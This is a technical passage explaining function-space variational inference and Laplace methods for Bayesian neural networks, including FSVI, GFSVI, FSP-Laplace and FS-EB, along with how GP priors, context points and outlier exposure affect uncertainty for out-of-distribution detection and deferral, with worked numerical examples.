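Suppose a GP has the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, and we observe the value 1 at $x = 0$ with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior at $x = 0$ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and its divergence from the prior is 0.22. At $x = 2$ the divergence is only about 0.00004. The divergence over both inputs together is still 0.22, because once $f(0)$ is known, the prior and the posterior give the same distribution for the rest of the function. Sun and colleagues show that the divergence of an exact posterior from its prior always comes entirely from the observed inputs.

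This explains why their first algorithm failed. It had an adversary search for the set of inputs with the largest divergence while the network tried to reduce it. The adversary tended to pick inputs near the training data, so nothing pushed the network towards the prior elsewhere, and elsewhere is where a deferral system needs it. Sun and colleagues switched to sampling. Each training step then goes as follows:

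1. Draw a batch of training examples, and some random inputs from the region where the model will have to make predictions.
2. Draw several functions from the network and evaluate them at all these inputs.
3. Estimate how the KL divergence at these inputs changes with the means and variances of the weights.
4. Adjust the means and variances to improve the fit, minus $\lambda$ times the divergence.

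Sun and colleagues use the term "measurement points" for the inputs in the penalty, and several later papers call them "context points". Step 3 is awkward because the network's outputs have no density that can be written down. The algorithm uses the spectral Stein gradient estimator, which estimates the slope of a log density from samples alone. This means the prior also needs no density, so a builder could use random step functions. In principle, the weight $\lambda$ should be one over the training set size. But a few context points underestimate the full divergence, so Sun and colleagues used one over the batch size, which makes the penalty much heavier.

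They also proved that the best solution is the exact posterior if the true posterior and all the candidate approximations are GPs, and each set contains every training input plus at least two random points drawn from the whole domain. Practical training meets neither condition, but the method worked on small problems. Given 20 noisy observations of a sine wave and a periodic kernel, a network with five layers of 500 ReLU units continued the wave much as the exact GP did, though with slightly too little uncertainty. Nothing in the architecture was periodic, so the pattern must have come from the prior.

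### Why the divergence is usually infinite

Sun and colleagues warned that the divergence could be infinite. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is infinite for every non-degenerate GP prior, meaning one whose values can vary freely at arbitrarily many inputs. The GP with the kernel above is non-degenerate.

A model with two weights is enough to see why. Let $f(x) = w_1 x + w_2$, so that every function is a straight line. Then for all values of the weights,

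$$f(0) - 2f(1) + f(2) = 0$$

Under the GP, the same combination is a Gaussian variable with variance of about 3.1, so it has zero probability of being exactly zero. The model puts all of its probability on an event that has probability zero under the prior, so the KL divergence is infinite. With only two inputs, the divergence would be finite, because a line can pass through any two values.

Adding weights only raises the number of inputs at which the problem appears. At $k+1$ inputs, the outputs of a network with $k$ weights lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions inside a space of $k+1$ dimensions, and a non-degenerate GP assigns such a surface zero probability. The proof by Burt and colleagues applies to the divergence in either direction and requires only a mild smoothness condition, which networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units meet.

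Replacing the GP with another neural network doesn't necessarily help. Burt and colleagues show that the divergence is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer each but different widths, and they conjecture the same for most pairs of different architectures. The safe case is a prior and a posterior that share an architecture, for which

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

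The left side is finite whenever the right side is, and it can be smaller because it ignores differences between weight settings that compute the same function.

In practice, training evaluates the divergence at a few dozen context points instead of computing the supremum. For a large network, this value is usually finite, so training can run, but it depends on the number of points and has no finite limit as that number grows. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, argue that this explains why Sun and colleagues had to add Gaussian noise to the function values to keep training stable.

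Burt and colleagues also measured the error introduced by the approximations themselves, using Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the divergence is finite. In one test they drew a function from a model with 20 features, took 40 noisy observations of it, and fitted the same model by several methods. All the methods that approximated the divergence from finite sets overfitted to some degree. Drawing new context points at every step came closest to the true posterior, and adding the Stein estimator generally made the results worse. Comparing posteriors directly is a sensible test because a deferral system depends on the posterior, and a model can predict well even when its posterior is badly wrong.

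None of this means that a network is bad at imitating a GP. Burt and colleagues point out that well-known approximations with finitely many features imitate GPs successfully, even though their KL divergence from the GP is infinite too. The fault lies in the measure, so one remedy is to change it. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, use the Wasserstein distance, which for Gaussian distributions with means $m_p, m_q$ and covariances $C_p, C_q$ is

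$$W^2 = \|m_p - m_q\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(C_p) + \mathrm{tr}(C_q) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(C_p^{1/2} C_q C_p^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

Suppose that at two inputs the prior covariance is the identity, while the approximate posterior has covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, which fixes the function's value at the second input. With equal means, the squared Wasserstein distance is $W^2 = 2 + 1 - 2 = 1$, but the KL divergence is infinite.

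Generalised variational inference justifies replacing the KL penalty. It treats the ELBO as a loss plus a penalty and allows other penalties, as long as they are zero only when the approximate posterior and the prior are the same. With another penalty, the optimum is no longer guaranteed to be the member of the variational family closest to the true posterior in KL divergence.

Wild and colleagues then use a neural network for the posterior mean and a sparse GP, which summarises the data by a small set of representative inputs, for the covariance. Computing the penalty on a batch of $N_B$ examples takes on the order of $N_S^2 N_B + N_S^3$ operations, where $N_S$ is the size of a subsample of inputs, perhaps 100. This is a modest amount of computation, although inverting the kernel matrix can be numerically unstable. The more serious drawback for deferral is that the network contributes nothing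 to the variance. With the paper's standard kernel, uncertainty depends on distance between raw inputs, which is unreliable for images.

### FSVI: a prior that the network can match

Rudner and colleagues kept the KL divergence and ensured it was finite by restricting the prior. In their method, function-space variational inference (FSVI), a Gaussian prior over the weights of the same network induces the prior over functions. Computing the divergence still requires the density of the outputs and a search over input sets.

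They deal with the density by linearising the network around its mean weights $m$. If the weights have covariance $S$, the outputs at a set of inputs $X$ are approximately

$$f(X) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(X; m),\ J(X)\,S\,J(X)^\top\big)$$

where $J$ again holds the sensitivity of the outputs to each weight. The Laplace approximation uses the same formula after training. FSVI uses it during training, so the penalty can shape $S$ itself.

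In the straight-line model, $J(x) = (x, 1)$. If $w_1$ has variance 0.04 and $w_2$ has variance 0.01, independently, the output variance is

$$0.04\,x^2 + 0.01$$

which is 0.05 at $x = 1$ and 4.01 at $x = 10$. It is tempting to read this as uncertainty growing away from the data, but the formula has its minimum at $x = 0$ wherever the data were. If all the training examples lay near $x = 10$, a model with independent weights would still be most certain at zero. Letting the weights covary would fix this, at the price of a far larger $S$. FSVI treats the weights as independent. Rudner and colleagues cite research finding that deep networks, unlike shallow ones, can represent complicated covariances between outputs even so.

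With Gaussians on both sides, the KL divergence has a closed form at any finite set. FSVI draws several sets of context points at each step and charges for the set with the largest divergence:

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid f)] - \max_{X \in \text{sampled sets}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q(f(X))\,\|\,\tilde p(f(X))\big)$$

The tildes mark the linearised distributions. Suppose all means are zero and the prior in the straight-line model gives both weights variance 1. The divergence is 1.36 for a set containing only $x = 1$ and 1.13 for a set containing only $x = 10$, so the penalty is the larger value, 1.36. A single set containing both inputs would give 2.94, which equals the divergence between the weight distributions because two points on a line determine both weights. The sampled maximum can therefore fall well short of the supremum, and Rudner and colleagues themselves call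 the estimator crude.

For a network with millions of weights, even $J S J^\top$ takes a lot of computation, so FSVI applies the covariance formula only to the last layer and uses a single random draw for the weights of all earlier layers. This introduces bias, which is small when the earlier weights have small variances. Each weight has both a mean and a variance, which roughly doubles the number of trained parameters, and each training step requires extra passes over the context points. At test time, FSVI averages several passes through the original network, each with a different draw of the weights, so the linearisation affects predictions only through its effect on training.

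The drawback of the safe case is that the builder must again choose a prior on weights. Rudner and colleagues pick one that makes the outputs highly uncertain at the context points, which may be all a deferral system needs. But the builder can't directly specify that the function should be periodic, or how far apart two inputs should be before their outputs become unrelated. Cinquin and Bamler add that rounding errors can make the two distributions behave as if they covered different sets of functions, so even FSVI needs a little artificial noise to stay stable.

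### GFSVI: a divergence that stays finite

Cinquin and Bamler combined FSVI's linearised network with a real GP prior and repaired the divergence instead of the prior. Their method is called generalised function-space variational inference (GFSVI). At $M$ context points, let the network's outputs have mean $m_q$ and covariance $\Sigma_q$, and let the prior have $m_p$ and $\Sigma_p$. GFSVI adds the same small amount to the diagonal of both covariances,

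$$\Sigma^{\gamma} = \Sigma + \gamma M I$$

and then uses the ordinary formula for two Gaussians:

$$\hat D^{\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(m_q - m_p)^\top(\Sigma_p^{\gamma})^{-1}(m_q - m_p) + \mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma_p^{\gamma})^{-1}\Sigma_q^{\gamma} - I\big) - \log\det\big((\Sigma_p^{\gamma})^{-1}\Sigma_q^{\gamma}\big)\Big]$$

Return to the case where the posterior covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and the prior covariance is the identity. Without $\gamma$, the determinant is zero and its negative logarithm is infinite. Now add $\gamma = 0.1$ to each diagonal entry, leaving out the factor $M$. The first direction still matches and costs nothing. In the second, the variances are 0.1 and 1.1, and the cost is

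$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{0.1}{1.1} - 1 - \ln\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right] \approx 0.74$$

The penalty is about 2.95 with $\gamma = 0.001$ and about 11 with $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, the value Cinquin and Bamler used. Once $\gamma$ is small, each tenfold reduction adds roughly 1.15 for every direction in which the network can't vary.

The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$, a constant that a person chose. This doesn't affect training in directions where the network can't vary whatever its weights, because each of those directions adds the same amount to every candidate solution. In other directions, a larger $\gamma$ weakens the prior. Cinquin and Bamler recommend making $\gamma$ as small as numerical stability allows, and they found similar results over a wide range of values. Where the ordinary KL divergence exists, the regularised one approaches it as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

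In each training step, GFSVI computes the expected fit on a batch of examples, draws new context points, and evaluates the penalty $\hat D^{\gamma}$ there. It then adjusts the means and variances of the weights to increase the expected fit minus this penalty. GFSVI uses the linearised network for both terms, which Cinquin and Bamler found more stable than FSVI's mix of the linearised and original networks. Because both distributions in the penalty are explicit Gaussians, GFSVI needs neither the Stein estimator nor samples of noise.

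With high probability, the error in estimating the divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of context points, so halving the error bound takes four times as many points. The bound's constant depends on $\gamma$, and it isn't obvious how much it guarantees at $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, though the estimates settled quickly in the experiments. Each step also requires factorising an $M \times M$ matrix, which takes on the order of $M^3$ operations, or about a million for 100 points and a billion for 1,000.

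GFSVI works with any GP prior whose variance has a finite average over the input region, a condition most common kernels meet. It makes the objective well defined, but it doesn't enable the network to represent every function in the prior. As with the Wasserstein method, the objective also lacks the ELBO's guarantee of being a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. It can exceed $\log p(D)$ when $\gamma$ is very large, because the penalty nearly vanishes.

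### FSP-Laplace: penalise one function, then add the spread

A variational method has to learn a distribution throughout training. Cinquin and colleagues avoid this in FSP-Laplace by training a single ordinary network under a GP penalty and working out the uncertainty afterwards. The training loss is

$$R(w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid f(x_i; w)) + \frac{1}{2}\,\|f(\cdot\,; w) - \mu\|_k^2$$

where $\mu$ is the prior mean and the norm measures how implausible a departure from it is under the kernel $k$. No divergence between two distributions appears, so the infinite KL never arises. The norm has no general closed form for a neural network, so the method approximates it at a set of context points $C$:

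$$\|f - \mu\|_k^2 \approx \big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big)^\top K(C, C)^{-1}\big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big)$$

Here $K(C, C)$ is the matrix of prior covariances between the context points. For example, with context points at 0 and 0.1, the same kernel as before, and a prior mean of zero, the penalty (half the squared norm) is 0.50 if the network outputs 1 at both points. If it outputs 1 and −1, the penalty is about 100, because under this kernel the function should have nearly the same value at two inputs this close. The approximation always underestimates the true norm, since it misses any sharp variation between context points.

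Ordinary training can be interpreted as finding the most probable weights, but functions have no probability density to maximise. Cinquin and colleagues instead use a weak mode, which is defined by comparing the probabilities of ever smaller balls around two functions. They prove that minimisers of a relaxed version of the loss are weak modes, and that these minimisers converge to a minimiser of the loss over functions the network can represent. The limit is only conjectured to be a weak mode of the posterior restricted to those functions.

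After training, the method linearises the network at the trained weights $w^*$ and computes the precision, the inverse of the covariance, of a Gaussian over the weights:

$$\Lambda \approx J(C)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} J(C) + \sum_i J(x_i)^\top H_i\, J(x_i)$$

The first term converts the GP prior into a precision (inverse variance) on the weights. The second adds information from the training data, where $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss at example $i$. For a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, and a context point at $x = 2$ where the prior variance is 1, the first term is $2^2/1 = 4$. A training example at $x = 1$ with noise variance 0.25 adds another $1^2/0.25 = 4$. The terms sum to 8, so the weight has variance 1/8, and the output variance at $x = 2$ falls from 1 under the prior to $2^2/8 = 0.5$.

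The same model shows how a prior can specify variances that a network can't represent. Suppose we add a context point at $x = 10$, where the prior variance is also 1 and the value is almost unrelated to that at $x = 2$. The prior term rises to $4 + 100 = 104$. Before any data, the output variance is now 0.96 at $x = 10$ but only 0.04 at $x = 2$. One weight can't provide a variance of 1 at both inputs, so the model is far too certain at $x = 2$. A real network has many more weights, but Cinquin and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms. The model keeps the GP's structure only on the features that the trained network has learned, and it gives no probability to anything else.

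This limit matters for deferral, much as it did for the ensemble built on one frozen network. If a strange scan has the same output and the same sensitivities $J$ as a scan of a healthy eye, no choice of kernel at this last stage can give them different variances. The kernel can help only earlier, by making the network less likely to learn features that fail to separate the two scans.

FSP-Laplace needs few context points during training, because it draws new ones at every step, but many for the final covariance, which it computes once. A full covariance for ten million weights would have $10^{14}$ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The algorithm avoids building it by finding a small number $r$ of directions that capture most of the prior term and working only within them. With $r = 100$, it stores a billion numbers for the same network, or about four gigabytes. The most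 compute-intensive factorisation takes on the order of $p r^2$ operations for $p$ weights. The method also makes a pass over the training data to add the second term.

Rounding errors can make a direction look almost unconstrained and greatly inflate the variance. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, data can't raise the output variance above its prior value, so the algorithm uses this rule as a heuristic and discards the least constrained directions until no context point violates it. This check doesn't cover inputs far from every context point. Discarding a direction also removes its variance everywhere, so the heuristic may remove some real uncertainty.

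As with any Laplace approximation, the result is a single Gaussian around one solution. It can't represent several quite different explanations of the data, whereas a deep ensemble sometimes can.

### FS-EB: a penalty for ordinary training

*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) proposes an even simpler method, function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB). It adds one penalty to standard training and needs no covariance over the weights.

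The derivation starts from an imaginary dataset. Suppose someone had labelled the context points $C$ and every label was a vector of zeros. In classification, the network's outputs are the logits, and equal logits mean equal probabilities for all classes, so a label of zeros amounts to "no idea". Combining these imaginary observations with an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights gives a posterior, and FS-EB uses that posterior as the prior for the real data. Up to a constant, the negative log of this prior is

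$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_{k} f_k(C)^\top K^{-1} f_k(C) + \frac{\tau_w}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad K = h(C)\,h(C)^\top + I$$

where $f_k(C)$ holds the logits for class $k$ at the context points, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_w$ set the strength of the two parts. The second part is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The features $h$ come from a fixed copy of the network, either pretrained or randomly initialised, and they decide which context points should have similar outputs.

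For example, a single context point whose features have squared length 3 gives $K = 4$. With $\tau_f = 1$, a two-class network that outputs logits of 4 and 0 at that point gives the first class a probability of 0.98 and receives a penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 16/4 = 2$. Logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.5. The penalty therefore grows with confidence at context points, and training can lower it by reducing confidence wherever no labelled example requires it.

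In each training step, the method draws a batch of training examples and a batch of context points, runs the network on both, obtains the fixed features of the context points, and adds the penalty to the loss. One random draw per step is enough. The extra batch and a small matrix inversion add overhead that the paper describes as minimal. Prediction takes the same compute as for any single network.

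FS-EB is formally variational inference with a Gaussian over the weights, but the paper fixes the variance of that Gaussian at a tiny value, such as $10^{-20}$, so every draw gives practically the same function. The mutual information between draws is therefore close to zero for every input and can't separate an unfamiliar scan from an ambiguous familiar one. This hardly matters under Band and colleagues' referral rule, which sends both to a specialist, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to collect more data.

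FS-EB is also close to training a network to give uncertain predictions on outliers. The probabilistic derivation determines the form of the penalty, but how far the uncertainty extends beyond the context points depends on the network and on how well those points cover the inputs the model later receives.

### What each method can express

Methods called "function-space" give a builder rather different things. They all need well-chosen context points or representative inputs, a requirement the table leaves out.

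| Method | Prior the builder can state | Source of the spread | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional BNN (Sun and colleagues) | A GP, or any process that can be sampled | Random weights in the whole network | A finite KL divergence from a non-degenerate GP |
| Wasserstein method (Wild and colleagues) | A GP | A sparse GP beside the network | Spread that comes from the network's own features |
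| FSVI | Only what a weight prior on the same architecture induces | Random weights in the whole network | A chosen kernel, such as a periodic one |
| GFSVI | A GP | Random weights in a linearised network | Prior functions outside the linearised network's reach |
| FSP-Laplace | A GP | A Gaussian over a limited set of weight directions | Several distinct solutions, or variance outside the learned features |
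| FS-EB | Zero-centred outputs, with similarity set by fixed features | Almost none | Disagreement between plausible functions |

A builder who only needs low confidence on roughly foreseeable inputs could reasonably start with FS-EB, because it changes so little. If the score must separate ignorance from ambiguity, FSVI, GFSVI and FSP-Laplace are better candidates. The choice among them depends partly on whether anyone has prior knowledge that a kernel could express. Somebody usually does for sea currents or atmospheric carbon dioxide, but the case for a GP prior is weaker for photographs of retinas.

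### Newer work

*Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) treats inference as optimisation over probability distributions on a chosen space of functions. Its method follows a Wasserstein gradient flow, a form of gradient descent that moves a whole distribution instead of a single set of weights. The method is more general than inference with GPs, but the user has to specify the function space explicitly, whereas a GP requires only the function's values at finitely many inputs. The open-source Python package laplax fits Laplace approximations to networks written in JAX.

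*Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2026) presents FiD-GP, which is a weight-space method despite its name. Its Gaussian prior is over a small matrix of "inducing weights", not over the network's outputs at chosen inputs. The method generates the full network's weights from this matrix. The infinite divergence doesn't arise because the prior and posterior are distributions over the same finite set of weights.

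FiD-GP mainly contributes compression and a more flexible posterior. A normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations, turns a simple Gaussian over the inducing weights into a distribution that can have several peaks. Lin and colleagues report that the method uses about 51% fewer parameters than the original network but more computation at prediction time. The computation per layer includes terms that grow with the cube of the inducing matrix's dimensions, so the savings depend on keeping that matrix small.

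FiD-GP also computes an OOD score that doesn't use the spread of predictions. For each input, it multiplies a layer's features by the gradient of the loss, using a pseudo-label because the true label is unknown. It then measures how much of the resulting vector lies outside the space spanned by the inducing weights. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

Lin and colleagues describe the separation between familiar and OOD inputs as theoretically guaranteed, but the guarantee holds only if a margin $S$ exceeds twice the size of an error term $E$. They report $S \approx 0.15$ against $2\|E\| \approx 0.06$, but acknowledge that they can't prove the condition in general because the OOD distribution is unknown during training. A clinic that doesn't know which cameras its scans will come from therefore can't treat the theorem as a guarantee about those scans.

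## Choosing the prior and the context points

A network fitted closely to a prior will be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior implies it, because Bayes' rule alone doesn't guarantee that uncertainty. Suppose only two functions are possible and their values differ at every input. Enough data will identify the right one, leaving no uncertainty even at inputs far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this example to argue that high uncertainty away from the data has to come from the prior over functions. They then test which priors provide it.

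### Which priors stay uncertain away from the data

When a Bayesian network fails to flag OOD inputs, the cause could be a crude approximation to the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning ruled this out by using exact inference. With suitable priors on its weights, a network with infinitely wide layers is exactly a GP, and for regression its posterior has a formula. The kernel depends on the network's activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

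$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on $x_*$ and the training inputs $x_i$.

The radial basis function kernel, also called the squared exponential, is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, where $l$ is the length-scale. With this kernel, the first term above is the same at every input. The sum is close to zero unless some training input lies within a few length-scales, so uncertainty falls only near data. In an experiment with 20 training points from two clusters in a plane, the region of low uncertainty closely matched the clusters.

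The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance changes with the input, and its covariance doesn't depend simply on distance. With one input, one hidden layer and unit prior variances, the prior variance is

$$1 + \frac{1 + x^2}{2}$$

which is 1.5 at $x = 0$ and 51.5 at $x = 10$. Now suppose we observe the function without noise at $x = 3$ and $x = 9$. At $x = 6$, halfway between, the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 still gives a variance of 0.9998. The ReLU kernel gives about 0.003, down from a prior variance of 19.5. Under this prior most units bend near zero, so the function is almost straight between 3 and 9, and two points nearly determine it. An unfamiliar scan that falls between two familiar groups could get a low uncertainty score for the same reason.

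D'Angelo and Henning found this pattern when they drew training points from two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain inside the inner ring and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU networks were not. Two less common architectures did better in these small problems. One was networks with cosine activations, which have a kernel close to the squared exponential. The other was radial basis function networks, whose units each respond to inputs near a centre. Their uncertainty was also high in the gaps, but it faded far from the origin because the prior places few centres there, so nearly all the functions it allows give the same output. A wider prior over the centres counteracts this.

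Real networks are finite, so the researchers repeated the tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights from a close approximation to the true posterior. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network. The uncertainty away from the data was very different depending on whether the researchers scaled down the prior variance of the weights with the network's width or left it fixed, although both versions fitted the data well.

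A builder can't simply choose a squared exponential kernel, because its advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained GPs to tell two handwritten digits apart using 1,000 images from MNIST, and repeated this for five pairs of digits. The unfamiliar inputs were the other eight digits and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
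|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

A short length-scale leaves some ordinary test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, and a long one includes unfamiliar images in that region. No length-scale avoids both problems, because some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. The researchers suggest that a better measure of similarity between images might help. When they searched planes through image space for the points where the ReLU kernel gave the lowest uncertainty, those points barely looked like digits. A high AUROC on two test sets therefore doesn't show that the kernel's uncertainty follows the data in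 general.

### Why a better prior can detect less

Prior knowledge can improve predictions while reducing uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning drew 35 noisy points from a sine wave and fitted two GPs, one with a squared exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel gave a lower test error, 0.014 compared with 0.029, though the margins of error overlapped. It also had the higher marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the training data. But the periodic GP's uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because there is little left to learn there if the function repeats.

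Whether this is a flaw depends on what should trigger deferral. The periodic model fails as an OOD detector, but if the wave continues, its predictions far from the training data are right, and passing them to a person would waste time. The danger is that a pattern may hold throughout the training data and then stop. For example, a weekly cycle in hospital admissions predicts next month's admissions well, but not admissions during an epidemic.

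Cinquin and Bamler set the parameters of their GP priors automatically by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is a common and sensible practice. But the marginal likelihood only measures how well a prior explains familiar data, and in the sine-wave example it is higher for the kernel that is less uncertain away from that data. A builder who tunes this way still needs to check the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs separately.

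### What more data does to the spread

More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty, and in some models it does so even at inputs that the data say nothing about. Take $f(x) = wx$, with prior variance 1 for $w$ and noise variance 1, and suppose all $N$ observations are at $x = 1$. The posterior variance of $w$ is $1/(N+1)$, so the output variance at $x = 3$ is

$$\frac{9}{N+1}$$

This is 9 before any data, 0.9 at $N = 9$ and 0.01 at $N = 899$. The uncertainty shrinks even though no observation was made near $x = 3$, because the model assumes that a single slope applies everywhere.

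A GP can behave very differently. Suppose all the observations are at one input, three length-scales from the test input. Under the squared exponential kernel the covariance between the two values is $\exp(-4.5)$, or 0.011. With the same unit variances, the posterior variance at the test input is

$$1 - 0.00012\,\frac{N}{N+1}$$

which stays above 0.9998 for any $N$. Observations spread over an interval can reduce it further, because functions under this kernel are so smooth that knowing one exactly on an interval would determine it everywhere. Rougher kernels don't have this weakness. Under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|/l)$, if all the data lie on one side of the test input and at least three length-scales away, the variance stays above 0.997 for any amount of data.

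Li and colleagues base an objection to epistemic uncertainty on this kind of shrinkage:

1. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior over the weights collapses to a single setting.
2. Epistemic uncertainty then disappears at every input.
3. OOD inputs still exist.
4. So epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure whether an input is OOD.

The one-weight model fits this argument exactly, but the GP is a counterexample to the second step. D'Angelo and Henning note that the variance needn't vanish outside the region the data come from, even with infinite data. The objection therefore applies to models in which familiar data eventually determine the whole function, and a builder has to find out whether a particular network is such a model.

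Li and colleagues' supporting experiment uses a model of this sort. They took fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, added a linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and fitted a Laplace approximation to that layer. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and the results approached those of a single conventional network. But a linear layer on fixed features is the one-weight model with more weights, so enough varied data was bound to have this effect. Li and colleagues also plotted the highest class probability, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, rather than the mutual information.

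With little data, the trend can reverse, and detection can improve as training data is added. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a small weight-space Bayesian network on handwritten digits and used mutual information to detect pictures of clothing. AUROC rose from 0.816 with 500 training images to 0.840 with 1,000 and 0.938 with 5,000, probably because the network was still learning useful features. Over the same range, its accuracy on digits rose from 92.6% to 97.9%, and the AUROC for a conventional network's entropy rose from 0.52 to 0.79. These results show that a builder with a few thousand scans has no reason to leave any out of training, though they don't refute an argument about unlimited data.

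Mutual information did much worse in the same paper's tests on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.687 against 0.912 for predictive entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior over the weights. That may be right, but these tests also used a different network with pretrained weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the prior.

### Does a GP prior protect a finite network?

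Stating the prior over functions doesn't by itself stop the shrinkage. Give the one-weight model a GP prior through FSP-Laplace, with a single context point at $x = 3$, where the prior variance is 1. The prior then contributes a precision of 9 and each observation adds 1, so the variance at $x = 3$ is

$$\frac{9}{9+N}$$

This starts at the intended value of 1, but falls to 0.5 at $N = 9$ and 0.01 at $N = 899$. GFSVI gives the same result, apart from the negligible effect of its constant $\gamma$. As in the earlier FSP-Laplace example, one weight can't represent everything the GP prior specifies.

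Adding weights helps if some of them affect unfamiliar inputs without affecting familiar ones. For example, we can return to unit priors on the weights and add a second feature that is zero in every training example, with unit prior variance on its weight. If the test input has the value 3 for the original feature and 1 for the new one, its variance is $9/(N+1) + 1$, which never falls below 1. The black corner pixel described earlier works in the same way. But this protection is mostly lost if the new feature varies even slightly in training. If its variance around zero is 0.01, 100,000 examples reduce the variance of its weight to about 0.001.

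A finite network can therefore imitate a GP only while it has enough such loosely constrained directions. Cinquin and Bamler found that small ReLU networks tended to lose their uncertainty under a rough Matérn-1/2 prior, whereas small networks with smooth tanh activations could follow most standard GP priors. Since the comparison varied the architecture but not the amount of data, it doesn't show how long the protection lasts as a dataset grows.

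The weight of the penalty also matters. With the heavier weight that Sun and colleagues used, the variance of the one-weight model with its context point is $9/(9+B)$ at $x = 3$, where $B$ is the batch size. With batches of 100, it stays at 0.083 however many examples there are. The result is no longer the true posterior and may fit familiar data less well, but a builder who cares mainly about deferral might accept that.

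### What context points do

A GP prior covers every possible input, but training applies it only at the context points. Suppose the prior for one output at a context point has mean 0 and variance 1, and the network gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.1. The KL penalty is 5.2. Raising the variance to 1 would reduce it only to 4.5, while moving the mean to 0 would reduce it to 0.7. In this case the penalty mainly pushes the mean toward 0, so training will mostly make the network less confident there and will do less to make different draws of the weights disagree.

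As with FS-EB, how far the lower confidence extends to other inputs depends on the network and on how well the context points cover those inputs. D'Angelo and Henning note that choosing such a set of points in advance is hard in practice, and they consider it conceptually related to training on OOD data.

Outlier exposure is the direct form of such training. It adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

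$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), u)\big]$$

CE is cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), $x'$ is an outlier, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly training pushes the model toward uncertainty on outliers.

Outlier exposure is very close to FS-EB. In the earlier two-class example, the FS-EB penalty at a context point was 2 for logits of 4 and 0, and 0.5 for logits of 2 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the outlier exposure penalties for the same logits are 1.33 and 0.43 above their minimum. The two methods' penalties are almost identical when the logits are small. The main difference is that FS-EB uses a kernel to determine which context points should have similar outputs.

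The priors in FSVI and GFSVI also favour disagreement between draws of the weights, whereas the same flat prediction from every draw is enough for outlier exposure. Both approaches still require someone to guess which inputs will matter.

### The price of training for uncertainty

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using a set of other photographs called TIN-597 as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most sets of images from new classes. It didn't help detect handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs.

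Accuracy under covariate shift, however, fell by more than 10%. The shifted images came from two similar datasets and from versions of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. The researchers attribute this to training for uncertainty on a broad set of images, which also makes the network less sure of images it could have classified correctly. This hurts deferral because the model makes more mistakes and probably also sends people more cases it could have handled.

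Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar limit. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as "none of these", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

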